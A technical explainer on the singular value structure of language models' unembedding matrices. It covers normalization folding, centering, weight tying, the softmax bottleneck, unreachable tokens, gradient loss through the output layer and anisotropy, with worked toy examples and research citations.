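# The singular values of a language model's unembedding matrix and what they reveal about controlling its behavior

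## How hidden states become next-token predictions

The unembedding matrix, the last large table of numbers in a language model, turns the model's final internal state into one score for every token. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model reads and predicts. In code, the matrix is usually called lm_head. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and an internal state of 2,880 numbers, so its unembedding matrix has 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns.

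Everything a model computes must pass through the unembedding matrix before it can affect the text. Researchers have therefore asked what the matrix's structure reveals about a model's behavior, and whether changing the matrix changes that behavior. Their main tool is the singular value decomposition, which sorts the directions of the internal state by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. It takes little compute because it needs only the matrix's weights, without running the model on any text. A developer who wants to stop some kind of output might hope to find a few directions that produce it and weaken them.

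### From the final hidden state to a probability

A decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most language models since, first looks up a vector for each input token. It then passes these vectors through a series of layers. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on how transformers work, describes each layer as reading from a running vector and adding its result back to it. The running vector at each position in the text is the model's hidden state, a list of d numbers. The model predicts the next token using only the final hidden state, which is the one after the last layer.

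Before W, as the unembedding matrix will be called from here on, comes a normalization step. The older form is LayerNorm. It subtracts the average of the d coordinates from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies coordinate j by a learned number γⱼ (the gain) and adds a learned shift. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a simpler form, RMSNorm, which drops the subtraction and the shift. For a final hidden state r it computes

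z = r / √((r₁² + … + r_d²) / d), then hⱼ = γⱼ zⱼ.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019) suspected that LayerNorm's benefit came mostly from rescaling and little from recentering. In their experiments, RMSNorm, which only rescales, performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%. It has since become the usual choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the models that use it, and gpt-oss does too. The Pythia models, which are widely studied because 154 training checkpoints of each are public, still use LayerNorm.

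Both forms discard the length of the final hidden state. Doubling r does not change z, and RMSNorm's division gives every state the same length, √d, so only the state's direction affects the prediction. The division also makes the coordinates depend on each other, because enlarging one shrinks all the others. A change to the final hidden state can therefore affect the prediction directly, through W, or indirectly, through the shared scale. Xu (2026) isolates the direct effect in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* by holding the scale at its original value, which makes the rest of the path linear. Xu then repeats the measurements with the scale recomputed.

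The normalized state h now meets W. Each token t has its own row wₜ, and the token's score, its logit, is the dot product ℓₜ = wₜ · h. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

pₜ = exp(ℓₜ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ_N)),

where N is the number of tokens. Dividing one probability by another cancels the denominator, which leaves log(pₛ/pₜ) = ℓₛ − ℓₜ. The odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor, and no probability moves. Much of what follows turns on that fact.

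### The singular value decomposition of W

Any matrix can be written as a product of three simpler ones, W = UΣVᵀ. Spelled out term by term,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … , with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

The columns of V, written v₁, v₂ and so on, are the singular directions. They are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of hidden states. Each number σᵢ on the diagonal of Σ is a singular value, the factor by which W scales direction vᵢ. The matching column of U, uᵢ, is the direction's token pattern. It has one entry per token and gives the relative amounts by which the logits change when the state moves along vᵢ. The logits for a state h are the sum, over all the directions, of uᵢ multiplied by σᵢ and by how far h extends along vᵢ. Reversing the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the logits unchanged, so the choice of which end of a token pattern is positive is arbitrary.

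The square of σᵢ equals the sum, over all tokens, of (wₜ · vᵢ)². This sum weights every token equally, so a fragment of a script the model rarely writes has the same weight as the word "the". A large σᵢ therefore means that the vocabulary as a whole spreads widely along vᵢ, but it doesn't indicate whether the tokens that are plausible in a given sentence do.

An example with four tokens and three dimensions illustrates this process. After "She poured the milk into the", the hidden state, once normalized and scaled by the gain, might be h = (1, 0, 0.2).

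| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (3, 0, 0.5) | 3.1 | about 55% |
| glass | (3, 0, −0.5) | 2.9 | about 45% |
| table | (−3, 1, 0) | −3 | about 0.1% |
| zebra | (−3, −1, 0) | −3 | about 0.1% |

The three columns of this matrix are at right angles, so the singular directions are the three coordinate axes and the singular values are the column lengths, 6, 1.41 and 0.71. The first token pattern, (½, ½, −½, −½), separates cup and glass from table and zebra. The second separates table from zebra, and the third separates cup from glass.

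The hidden state extends one unit along the first direction, which adds 1 × 6 × ½ = 3 to the logits of cup and glass and subtracts 3 from the others. It does not extend along the second direction. It extends 0.2 units along the third, which raises the logit of cup by 0.1 and lowers that of glass by 0.1. Cup's lead of ten percentage points over glass comes entirely from this third direction, the one that W amplifies least. Something similar happens in real models.

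The unembedding matrices of language models have thousands of singular directions, so Xu sorts them by singular value and divides them into twenty equal bands. The top band holds the 5% of directions with the largest singular values, and the bottom band holds the 5% with the smallest. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 directions, so each band contains about 205.

### Preparing the matrix

One can load W from a model's files and decompose it as it stands. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, does so in five lines of code. The algebra is sound, but the raw matrix differs from the map that actually governs predictions, and the differences can be large enough to reorder the directions. Xu decomposes a prepared version,

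C · W · diag(γ) · R,

in which each added factor corrects for one feature of the path described above.

The factor diag(γ) folds the gain into the matrix. The model multiplies coordinate j by γⱼ just before W acts, so multiplying column j of W by γⱼ gives the same logits from the pre-gain state. Suppose the gain in the four-token model were (1, 1, 4). Folding it in would make the third column four times as long and raise its singular value from 0.71 to 2.83, which would move the direction that separates cup from glass from last place to second. Both rankings are correct, but one applies to steps taken after the gain and the other to steps taken before it. Unit steps before the gain are easier to compare across directions, because normalization gives every state the same length there. LayerNorm's learned shift does not need to be folded in, because it adds a fixed amount to each token's logit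 regardless of the state and so does not change the singular directions.

C does the centering: it subtracts the average row of W from every row. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, write out why this is harmless. The average logit equals the average row times the state, so subtracting the average row lowers all the logits by the same amount, and the probabilities, the training loss and its gradients stay the same. (Their interest is in training runs that break down when logits grow too large, which centering helps to prevent.)

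Skipping this subtraction can badly distort the decomposition. Adding (0, 0, 10) to every row of the four-token matrix raises all of our state's logits by 2, to 5.1, 4.9, −1 and −1, so cup keeps its 55%. No other state's prediction changes either. But the third column becomes (10.5, 9.5, 10, 10), with a length of 20.0, and the direction that the matrix amplified least now ranks first by a wide margin. Its token pattern is nearly flat, roughly (0.52, 0.47, 0.50, 0.50). Someone reading the raw decomposition would take this direction for the model's most powerful control, but almost all of its effect is a uniform shift in the logits, which the softmax ignores. Only the small difference between its cup and glass entries affects predictions. Subtracting the average row, (0, 0, 10), restores the original matrix and the original order.

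Large models have the same problem. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the average row with the top singular direction of the raw matrix in Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. By the end of training the two were almost parallel in all three models, with an absolute cosine close to 1, and centering lowered the ratio of the largest singular value to the next. This gives some reason for caution about the spectra that Miyashita reports. In the raw matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first singular value is 5.92 times the second. A large average row would produce such a gap, but so could a direction with real influence on the output, and decomposing the raw matrix can't distinguish the two. If the first singular direction follows the average row, it also constrains all the others, because they must be orthogonal to it.

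Centering can change the predictions of Gemma 2, because the model caps its logits before the softmax. As Stollenwerk and colleagues note, it replaces each logit ℓ with c · tanh(ℓ/c), where c is 30 by default. This function flattens out for large values, so adding the same amount to every logit changes the gaps between the capped values. If the logits of cup and glass were both 20 higher, the cap would shrink the gap between them from about 0.20 to about 0.12. For models like this, centering is an approximation whose accuracy depends on the size of the shared shift.

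The last piece, R, is used only for models with LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates, so the result sums to zero and has no component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). The matrix still has some response to that direction, and a decomposition that includes it can give a high or low rank to an effect that cannot occur. Xu therefore rewrites the state in d − 1 coordinates. For Pythia-1B, which has 2,048 coordinates, the prepared matrix has 50,304 rows and 2,047 columns. The gain has to be folded into the matrix before this step, because the coordinates sum to zero only before the gain multiplies them. RMSNorm does not subtract the average, so Llama and Qwen models keep all d directions.

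Finding the singular values and directions takes little computing. Xu computes the much smaller square matrix WᵀW (2,047 by 2,047 for Pythia-1B) and decomposes it instead of the tall matrix W. The eigenvectors of WᵀW are the singular directions, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values.

Folding and centering are long-standing practices in the study of model internals, and *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) lists both among its standard preprocessing steps. The popular library TransformerLens used to apply both by default when it loaded a model, but version 3.0 keeps the raw weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. The same decomposition of the same model can therefore give different top directions under the old and new interfaces, with no error message. In TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, the function that folds the normalization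 can also remove the direction that LayerNorm's subtraction leaves unused. According to the documentation, users should disable this option for RMSNorm models, which do use that direction.

### Models that use one matrix twice

A language model also has an input embedding, a table with one row per token from which it looks up a vector for each token it reads. This table has the same shape as the unembedding matrix, and some models use a single matrix for both, which is called weight tying. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) recommended weight tying for the recurrent networks of the time. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, tying cut the paper's large model from 66 to 51 million parameters and lowered its test perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 78.4 to 74.3.

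Whether a current model ties its embedding and unembedding matrices depends largely on its size. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two matrices make up over 73% of the parameters in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, but only about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters share one matrix, while those with 8 billion or more have two. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2 as untied. OpenAI gives a combined 1.16 billion parameters for embedding and unembedding in gpt-oss, which is twice 201,088 × 2,880, so the two matrices must be separate.

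When a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the matrix's structure might reflect how the model reads tokens as much as how it predicts them. Press and Wolf explained why most of the updates to a shared row should come from prediction. In a single training step, the gradient for the output row of token k is pₖh, or (pₖ − 1)h if k is the token that came next. Every row in the vocabulary is updated this way at every step, whereas the input role updates a row only when the model reads its token.

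Lopardo and colleagues found the same in transformers. They compared the shared matrix of one version of OLMo-1B with the two separate matrices of another version, after fitting the best linear map between each pair. The average cosine similarity of corresponding tokens was 0.719 with the output matrix and 0.525 with the input matrix. The two versions had been trained on different releases of the same dataset, so tying was not the only difference between them. But the shared matrix of GPT-Neo-2.7B was also closer to the output matrix of Pythia-2.8B, which has separate matrices, than to its input matrix (0.637 against 0.507). The bias towards the output matrix shrank when the researchers scaled up the input gradients during training.

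It seems reasonable to read the singular directions of a tied matrix mainly as a record of how the model predicts, since a tied matrix produces logits in exactly the same way as an untied one. Tying makes a practical difference when someone edits the matrix, because the edit also changes the embeddings of the prompt's tokens unless the editor first makes a separate copy for the output.

### What the last step leaves open

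Even a carefully prepared W describes only the last step of the computation, and the hidden state can contain information that W doesn't carry into the prediction. In an example from He and colleagues, Pythia-1B at training step 1,000 preferred the wrong verb, "is", after the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". When they kept the same hidden state but swapped in the unembedding matrix from the end of training, the preference changed to "are". Across many such prompts, a linear classifier could tell from the hidden states whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's own matrix produced a preference for the matching verb.

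In that case, the hidden state already contained information that training had not yet adjusted the matrix to carry into the output. An engineer might create the same condition on purpose by weakening a few singular directions, which changes the output but leaves the layers that produced the state unchanged. Does the structure of W show where a behavior can be controlled, and does intervening there change the behavior itself?

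## What the rank of the output layer limits

The shape of W already rules out some outputs, whatever the individual directions do. A logit vector of gpt-oss-120b has 201,088 entries, and the model computes all of them from 2,880 numbers. Written by columns, the logits are

ℓ = h₁c₁ + h₂c₂ + … + h_d c_d,

where cⱼ is column j of W. Every logit vector is a weighted sum of the same d columns, so it lies in a subspace of at most d dimensions. For gpt-oss-120b, that is about 1.4% of the dimensions of the full space. The token patterns from the singular value decomposition span the same subspace, and no hidden state can produce a logit change at right angles to all of them.

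This limit does not restrict the four-token model of the previous section. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax output, so three dimensions are enough to produce any set of positive probabilities for the four tokens. Without the third column, cup and glass would have the same row, (3, 0), and would get equal probabilities after every prompt, whatever the earlier layers computed.

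### The softmax bottleneck

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, turned this observation into a theorem about language. They considered a table A with one row per context and one column per token, in which each entry is the logarithm of the token's true probability in that context. The model's own table of logits is HWᵀ, where the rows of H are the hidden states, and its rank is at most d. To get every probability right, HWᵀ must equal A up to a constant added to each row. Adding such constants changes the rank by at most one. So if

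d < rank(A) − 1,

the model gets the distribution wrong in at least one context, however powerful the layers before W are.

Nobody can measure rank(A) because the true distribution is unknown. Yang and colleagues conjectured that it is high, perhaps as high as the vocabulary size, which was then around 100,000, while d was usually in the hundreds. They doubted that a few hundred basic patterns could generate all the ways that word probabilities depend on context. For example, "north" often precedes "korea" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. They also built an output layer without the limit, called a mixture of softmaxes, which computes several distributions for each context and averages the probabilities. The logarithm of an average is not a linear function of the logits, so the rank bound no longer applies. On Penn Treebank, the mixture lowered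 the test perplexity of a strong recurrent network from 57.3 to 54.44 with two million fewer parameters.

That gain fits the theory, but a mixture changes more than the rank. The theorem also gives no indication of how large the errors are: a probability that is off in the ninth decimal place violates it too. Later results suggest that the most likely tokens suffer little. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token in every context its correct probability, to any desired precision, for a vocabulary of any size. One way to see why is to place the rows of W evenly around a circle. A state that points at one token favors it over all the others, and lengthening the state raises that token's probability from 1/N towards 1, through every value in between. (Normalization fixes the state's length, but one spare coordinate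 that W ignores can take up the difference.)

*Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends the point to the top m tokens. Its bounds show that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for rather large m. It also derives a maximum for the number of probabilities that any trained matrix can specify. The limit therefore seems to affect mainly the unlikely tokens, whose probabilities the model cannot all get exactly right at once. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the bottleneck as a partial limit in practice, though the papers it cites for this include Basri and Jacobs (2026), which questions whether the limit matters much.

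### Tokens that can never rank first

Low rank also restricts how a model can order its tokens. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, give the example of four tokens and two dimensions, where only 12 of the 24 orderings can occur. Barring coincidences among the rows, changing the weights changes which orderings can occur but not how many. With some weights, none of the orderings that can occur puts a particular token first.

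Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, identified the geometric condition. The convex hull of a set of rows is the set of all their weighted averages. If token t's row lies inside the hull of the other rows, then

wₜ = Σ aₛwₛ, with every aₛ ≥ 0 and Σ aₛ = 1,

and taking the dot product with any state h gives ℓₜ = Σ aₛℓₛ. The token's logit is always a weighted average of other logits, and an average cannot exceed its largest member.

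Suppose we add a fifth token, mug, to the four-token model, with the row (1, 0, 0). This row is a third of cup's, plus a third of glass's, plus a sixth each of table's and zebra's. After "She poured the milk into the", mug gets a logit of 1, well below cup's 3.1 and glass's 2.9. No state can raise mug's probability above about 21%, and some other token will always be more likely.

How often this happens in real models depends on the number of dimensions. Demeter and colleagues trained small recurrent models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In one architecture, they classified 6,155 words as interior at 50 dimensions and 2,064 at 200. They recorded the highest probability each word reached anywhere in the training text, then averaged the 500 highest values in each group. At 200 dimensions, the average was 0.113% for interior words and 99.0% for the rest. The counts deserve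 little weight because the detection method was approximate and the researchers set its threshold to classify at least 1,000 words as interior.

Grivas and colleagues used an exact test for whether a token can ever rank first. A token t can do so if some state h satisfies (wₛ − wₜ) · h < 0 for every other token s, and linear programming can either find such a state or prove that none exists. They first ran a fast search that settled most tokens, then used the exact test on the rest. None of the seven language models they checked, which included BERT and GPT-2, had an unreachable token, meaning one that can never rank first, but 13 of the 143 translation models did. All 13 came from one family with 512 dimensions, and nearly all the affected tokens were rare fragments or noise. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same code found no unreachable tokens in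 two more transformer language models.

These models are old, and the higher dimension of newer models should make unreachable tokens less likely. With 10,000 random rows, Grivas and colleagues did not expect any unreachable tokens above about 30 dimensions, and current models have thousands. But low dimension can't fully explain unreachable tokens, since some of the translation models without them had only 256 dimensions.

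A developer could also create an unreachable token on purpose. Replacing a token's row with the average of all the other rows makes its logit equal to the average logit. The average of the logits' exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of their average, so the token's probability can't exceed 1/N, or about five in a million for gpt-oss-120b. This limit holds for every prompt, even if the developer retrains the earlier layers, as long as W doesn't change.

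But the guarantee covers only a single token. The same word can often still appear as a different sequence of tokens, which is partly why Grivas and colleagues expected little damage to translations. Sampling can also still draw the token occasionally. Generation software can prevent this by setting the token's logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero without changing W.

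Weakening a singular direction gives no such guarantee. If an editor multiplies a direction's singular value by any factor above zero, the rows that were weighted averages of other rows still are, and no new ones become so. A token that could rank first before the edit therefore still can, for some hidden state. Only removing directions can push a row into the hull. The result for random rows suggests that removing a few directions out of thousands would rarely do so, although trained rows are not random. An edit of this kind can still make a token much less likely in the states that the model actually reaches, but whether it does has to be tested empirically.

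### Small models that get worse late in training

The rank of W may also affect what a model learns. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) studied the training checkpoints of the Pythia models. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss on text from the training set fell and then rose late in training. For Pythia-160M, perplexity on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 24.6 at the best checkpoint to 32.9 at the final one.

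The singular values of W changed at roughly the same time. In the small models, they gradually became almost uniform, and then one abruptly spiked far above the others. The larger models did not show this pattern. Godey and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the matrix has reached its capacity, using every direction about equally before it degenerates. However, they don't mention centering W, so part of the spike may come from the average row and be harmless.

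One experiment separated the rank of W from the quality of the hidden states by freezing several pretrained models and training new output matrices of limited rank on about 150 million tokens. Performance dropped noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. This result is better evidence than the timing, because small models differ from large ones in many ways besides d. It also suggests that models with several thousand dimensions have more than the output layer needs.

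An estimate from text statistics points to a higher requirement. The researchers built tables of next-token probabilities for four-token contexts and measured how well a matrix of a given rank could approximate them. The error halved with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions but became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000. However, the tables contain probabilities rather than their logarithms, so their rank is not the rank(A) in Yang and colleagues' condition. The loss can also stay low without a close approximation of W. With low-rank output matrices trained for Pythia-1B, the loss began to rise only when the best approximation of W at the permitted rank had a relative error above 0.6. Removing directions from an existing W without retraining is a harsher test.

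### The gradient that does not get through

In training, the error signal passes backward through W. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is g = p − y, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. This gradient has N entries, but the layers before W receive only Wᵀg, which has d entries. The part of g orthogonal to all the columns of W does not reach those layers.

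Godey and Artzi measured the lost part of g on 10,000 web documents, using models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, and found that it was 95% to 99% as long as g. The surviving part is 14% to 31% as long as g, not 1% to 5%, because the two parts are perpendicular and their squared lengths add up to the squared length of g. This agrees with the cosine similarity between the surviving part and the full gradient, which Godey and Artzi report as mostly 0.1 to 0.3. For comparison, a gradient in a random direction would keep about √(d/N) of its length, which is 12% for a matrix the shape of gpt-oss-120b's.

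To test whether this slows learning, the researchers trained eight models of about two billion parameters on 11 billion tokens each. All eight had the same transformer layers, with a width of 4,096, but they limited the rank of the output matrix to values from 32 to 4,096. Models with higher ranks learned faster throughout training. The full-rank model needed 700 million tokens to match the final loss of the rank-32 model, a sixteenfold speedup.

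They also tried an artificial language in which each text repeats a single symbol. Two dimensions are enough to represent this language, but when the vocabulary had 131,072 symbols, a model with 576 dimensions failed to learn it at any learning rate they tried. They concluded that the bottleneck harms optimization even when it does not limit what the model can express.

Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts the measurement but disputes the conclusion. A state with d coordinates can move in only d directions, so the missing part of g describes changes that the state could not have made. Training still uses that part to update W. When Murugan removed it from those updates in a small model, the loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89, the largest increase in any test on that model.

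Limiting the rank of W also changes both the model's predictions and the training signal W sends back to the earlier layers. Murugan separated these effects by keeping the full matrix for predictions and for its own updates, and reducing the rank only of the signal to the earlier layers. At half rank, this raised the loss by 0.059, compared with 0.180 when the matrix itself had half rank. A simpler problem with the artificial language is that, at the largest vocabulary size, the model saw each symbol in only about five texts. Godey and Artzi count about 300 occurrences per symbol, but this includes repetitions within the same text.

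Murugan's largest model has 2.26 million parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of Godey and Artzi's, so the split between the two effects could be quite different at their scale. Still, the sixteenfold figure can't be treated as a measure of lost gradient alone. The artificial language is weak evidence until someone repeats the test with more texts per symbol. All of Godey and Artzi's attempts to reduce the loss of gradient, including a penalty that pushed W towards orthogonality, slowed training.

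### Low rank across many contexts

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026) find low rank in a much larger matrix. They take a set of text openings, called histories, append each of a set of continuations, called futures, and record the centered logits for the next token. Each history gets one row of the matrix, and each future gets a block of columns, one for each token in the vocabulary.

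If the only future is the empty one, the matrix is the model's table HWᵀ with its rows centered, and its rank cannot exceed d. With F futures, the bound applies to each block separately, so the whole matrix could have rank up to F × d if there are enough histories. A low rank for the whole matrix would mean that the same few relationships between histories hold whichever future follows, which the shape of W does not require.

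The matrix covered up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia text, with the 50 most likely tokens kept for each future. In every trained model, its singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α). The exponent α was 0.536 for OLMo-7b and between 0.56 and 0.58 for four models of about one billion parameters, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. The threshold is ½ because the squares i^(−2α) have a finite sum only when α is above it. The rank needed for a given relative accuracy then stays bounded as the matrix grows, whereas for α below ½ it grows in proportion to the matrix.

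An untrained OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374. Its output layer W has the same shape as the trained model's and imposes the same bound, so the low rank must come from training. It appeared early in pretraining, when the error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply. The error then slowly rose again.

"Approximately low rank" is a modest claim here, since the exponents are only just above the threshold. In a companion paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) measured the average error for OLMo2-1b at ranks from 5 to 500. The error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so increasing the rank tenfold removes only about a fifth of it. Decomposing W would not reveal this structure, because W only maps each hidden state to its logits, and the relationships between histories depend on how the earlier layers turn different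 texts into hidden states.

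## Anisotropy and rogue dimensions

The rank of W limits how many dimensions its rows can span, and trained rows spread unevenly across those dimensions. In many models they lie in a narrow cone, so unrelated tokens have vectors that point in similar directions. Hidden states often do the same. Researchers call this anisotropy and usually measure it as the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen pairs of vectors, which is close to zero when the vectors spread evenly around the origin. In 2019, Ethayarajh found that this average was close to 1 for word representations in GPT-2's final layer.

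When token vectors crowd around a common direction, the top singular direction of the uncentered unembedding matrix can be one that changes every token's logit by nearly the same amount, as in the uncentered four-token matrix. This makes the top directions hard to interpret without knowing what causes the crowding.

### How training pushes rare tokens together

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer to translate English into German and found that nearly all pairs of its word vectors had positive cosine similarity. Vectors from Word2Vec, an older method for learning word meanings, spread out in all directions, and so did the rows of the output matrix in a small classifier of handwritten digits.

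Their explanation starts from the gradient that Press and Wolf described. With learning rate η, one training step moves the row of the actual next token t by η(1 − pₜ)h, towards the final hidden state h, and moves the row of every other token k by −ηpₖh, away from h.

Training pulls a token's unembedding vector toward the hidden state when that token comes next and pushes it away when another token does. Common tokens come next often enough for the pulls to balance the pushes, but rare tokens are almost always pushed. If the hidden states share a direction, these pushes add up, and the vectors of all the rare tokens drift the same way.

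Gao and colleagues analyzed the extreme case of a token that never appears in the training text. Its row w affects the loss only through the average of log(exp(hᵢ · w) + Cᵢ), where Cᵢ is the sum of the other tokens' exponentials for hidden state hᵢ. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling as w moves in that direction, so no finite w minimizes it. They proved that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states does not contain the origin.

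They also argued that layer normalization makes this condition almost certain to hold, and a short calculation shows why. LayerNorm outputs hⱼ = γⱼzⱼ + βⱼ, where βⱼ is the learned shift and the zⱼ sum to zero. Dividing each coordinate by its gain and adding them up gives

h₁/γ₁ + … + h_d/γ_d = β₁/γ₁ + … + β_d/γ_d.

The right-hand side is the same for every state. If it is nonzero, either the vector with coordinates 1/γⱼ or its opposite has the same negative dot product with every state the model can produce. Moving a token's row along this vector lowers the token's logit by the same amount in every context. W can therefore hold a fixed penalty for each token, even if the model has no separate parameter for it. RMSNorm adds no shift and does not make the coordinates sum to zero, so in Llama and Qwen models, which use it, the rare tokens drift together only if the hidden states share a direction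 for some other reason.

For tokens that appear only rarely, Gao and colleagues split the loss into one part from the sentences without the token and another from the few sentences with it. Any two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same sentences. Under certain conditions on the shape of the loss, the row that minimizes a token's total loss is close to the row that minimizes the first part alone, so the two tokens' rows end up near each other.

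As a remedy, they added the average cosine similarity between rows to the training loss. This lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 by 2.0 and raised translation scores by about one point on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, later proved that the rows can still degenerate under certain conditions despite this penalty. Huang, Huang and colleagues, in *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, controlled the output matrix's singular values directly during training so that they fall off slowly.

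In 2021, Biś, Podkorytov and Liu gave a simpler description, tracing most of the crowding to a single shift of all the rows away from the origin. The rows are almost isotropic around their average, and the cone is roughly the range of directions they span when seen from the origin. Subtracting the average row from every row of W removes most of the cone.

### Why the average row moves

The gradient argument has a gap, because each push is proportional to pₖ, which is tiny for most rare tokens. If "cup" comes next in the four-token model after "She poured the milk into the", the row for cup moves by 0.45ηh, the row for glass by −0.45ηh, and the rows for table and zebra by only −0.001ηh each. Apart from rounding, these changes sum to zero, as they do at every step for any vocabulary, because the probabilities sum to one. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025)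 points out that the output layer's gradient therefore can't move the average row at all under plain gradient descent.

They blame Adam, the most widely used optimizer for language models. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. In their measurements, the squared gradients for a token's row were roughly proportional to the token's frequency. A token that is 10,000 times rarer than another therefore gets an effective learning rate about 100 times higher, so the updates to rare tokens are no longer small.

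The effect is clearest in Adam's first step, when every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, however small the gradient. In the four-token model, the row for cup would move a full step towards h and the rows for glass, table and zebra would each move a full step away, so the average row would move half a step away. With 100,000 tokens, the average row would move almost a full step away.

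Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this account with Coupled Adam, a variant of Adam that replaces each token's squared-gradient average with the average over the whole vocabulary. They trained pairs of models that differed only in how the optimizer treated the token vectors. They trained each of the smaller models in the table three times and each model with more than a billion parameters once.

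| Parameters | Training tokens | Length of average row relative to a typical row (Adam → Coupled Adam) | Test loss (Adam → Coupled Adam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.82 → 0.03 | 3.03 → 2.97 |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 0.73 → 0.01 | 2.68 → 2.65 |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.45 → 0.03 | 2.433 → 2.448 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 0.40 → 0.06 | 2.257 → 2.273 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.43 → 0.09 | 2.278 → 2.277 |
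| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.41 → 0.14 | 2.131 → 2.129 |

Changing one part of the optimizer nearly eliminates the shift, which is good evidence for the cause. The evidence that the shift harms prediction is much weaker. In the billion-parameter models, the loss rose with smaller amounts of data and fell by only 0.001 to 0.002 with larger amounts, a decrease that a second run could easily reverse. The gains are clearer in small models, but they may come partly from another effect of Coupled Adam, which also changes how fast the model learns rare tokens relative to common ones. A shift shared by all rows doesn't change the softmax output.

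Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also multiplied the shared squared-gradient average by factors from 1/32 to 32 in the 125-million-parameter model. Their isotropy score, which is 1 for evenly spread vectors, ranged from 0.97 to 0.01, while the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. The score also falls when the rows grow longer, so it exaggerates the change in shape. Removing the shift helped far more with word similarity. In the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, it raised the correlation between the cosine similarities of word vectors and human similarity ratings from 0.05 to 0.57.

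### The frequency direction

If Adam moves rare tokens further than common ones, the direction of the average row should also separate the two groups. Row lengths are consistent with this. With ordinary Adam, rare tokens tended to have longer rows in every model, with correlations between token frequency and row length from −0.41 to −0.66. With Coupled Adam, the correlation was positive. In the models that He and colleagues examined, the average row is nearly parallel to the top raw direction, so that direction should largely track token frequency.

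It has two effects on the logits, and only one of them matters for prediction. Write w̄ for the average row and v for the top raw direction. When the state moves one unit along v, the logit of token t changes by

wₜ · v = w̄ · v + (wₜ − w̄) · v.

Centering removes the term w̄ · v, which is the same for every token. The remaining term raises the logits of common tokens relative to those of rare ones, or the reverse.

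If a vocabulary has 900 rare tokens whose rows extend 10 units along a singular direction v and 100 common tokens whose rows extend 8, the singular value for v is √(900 × 100 + 100 × 64), or about 310. The average row extends 9.8 units. Centering subtracts this average, which leaves the rare rows at 0.2 units and the common rows at −1.8 and reduces the singular value to about 19. That could move the direction from first place to the middle of the spectrum. But with or without centering, moving the state one unit against v multiplies the odds of any common token over any rare one by e², or about 7.4.

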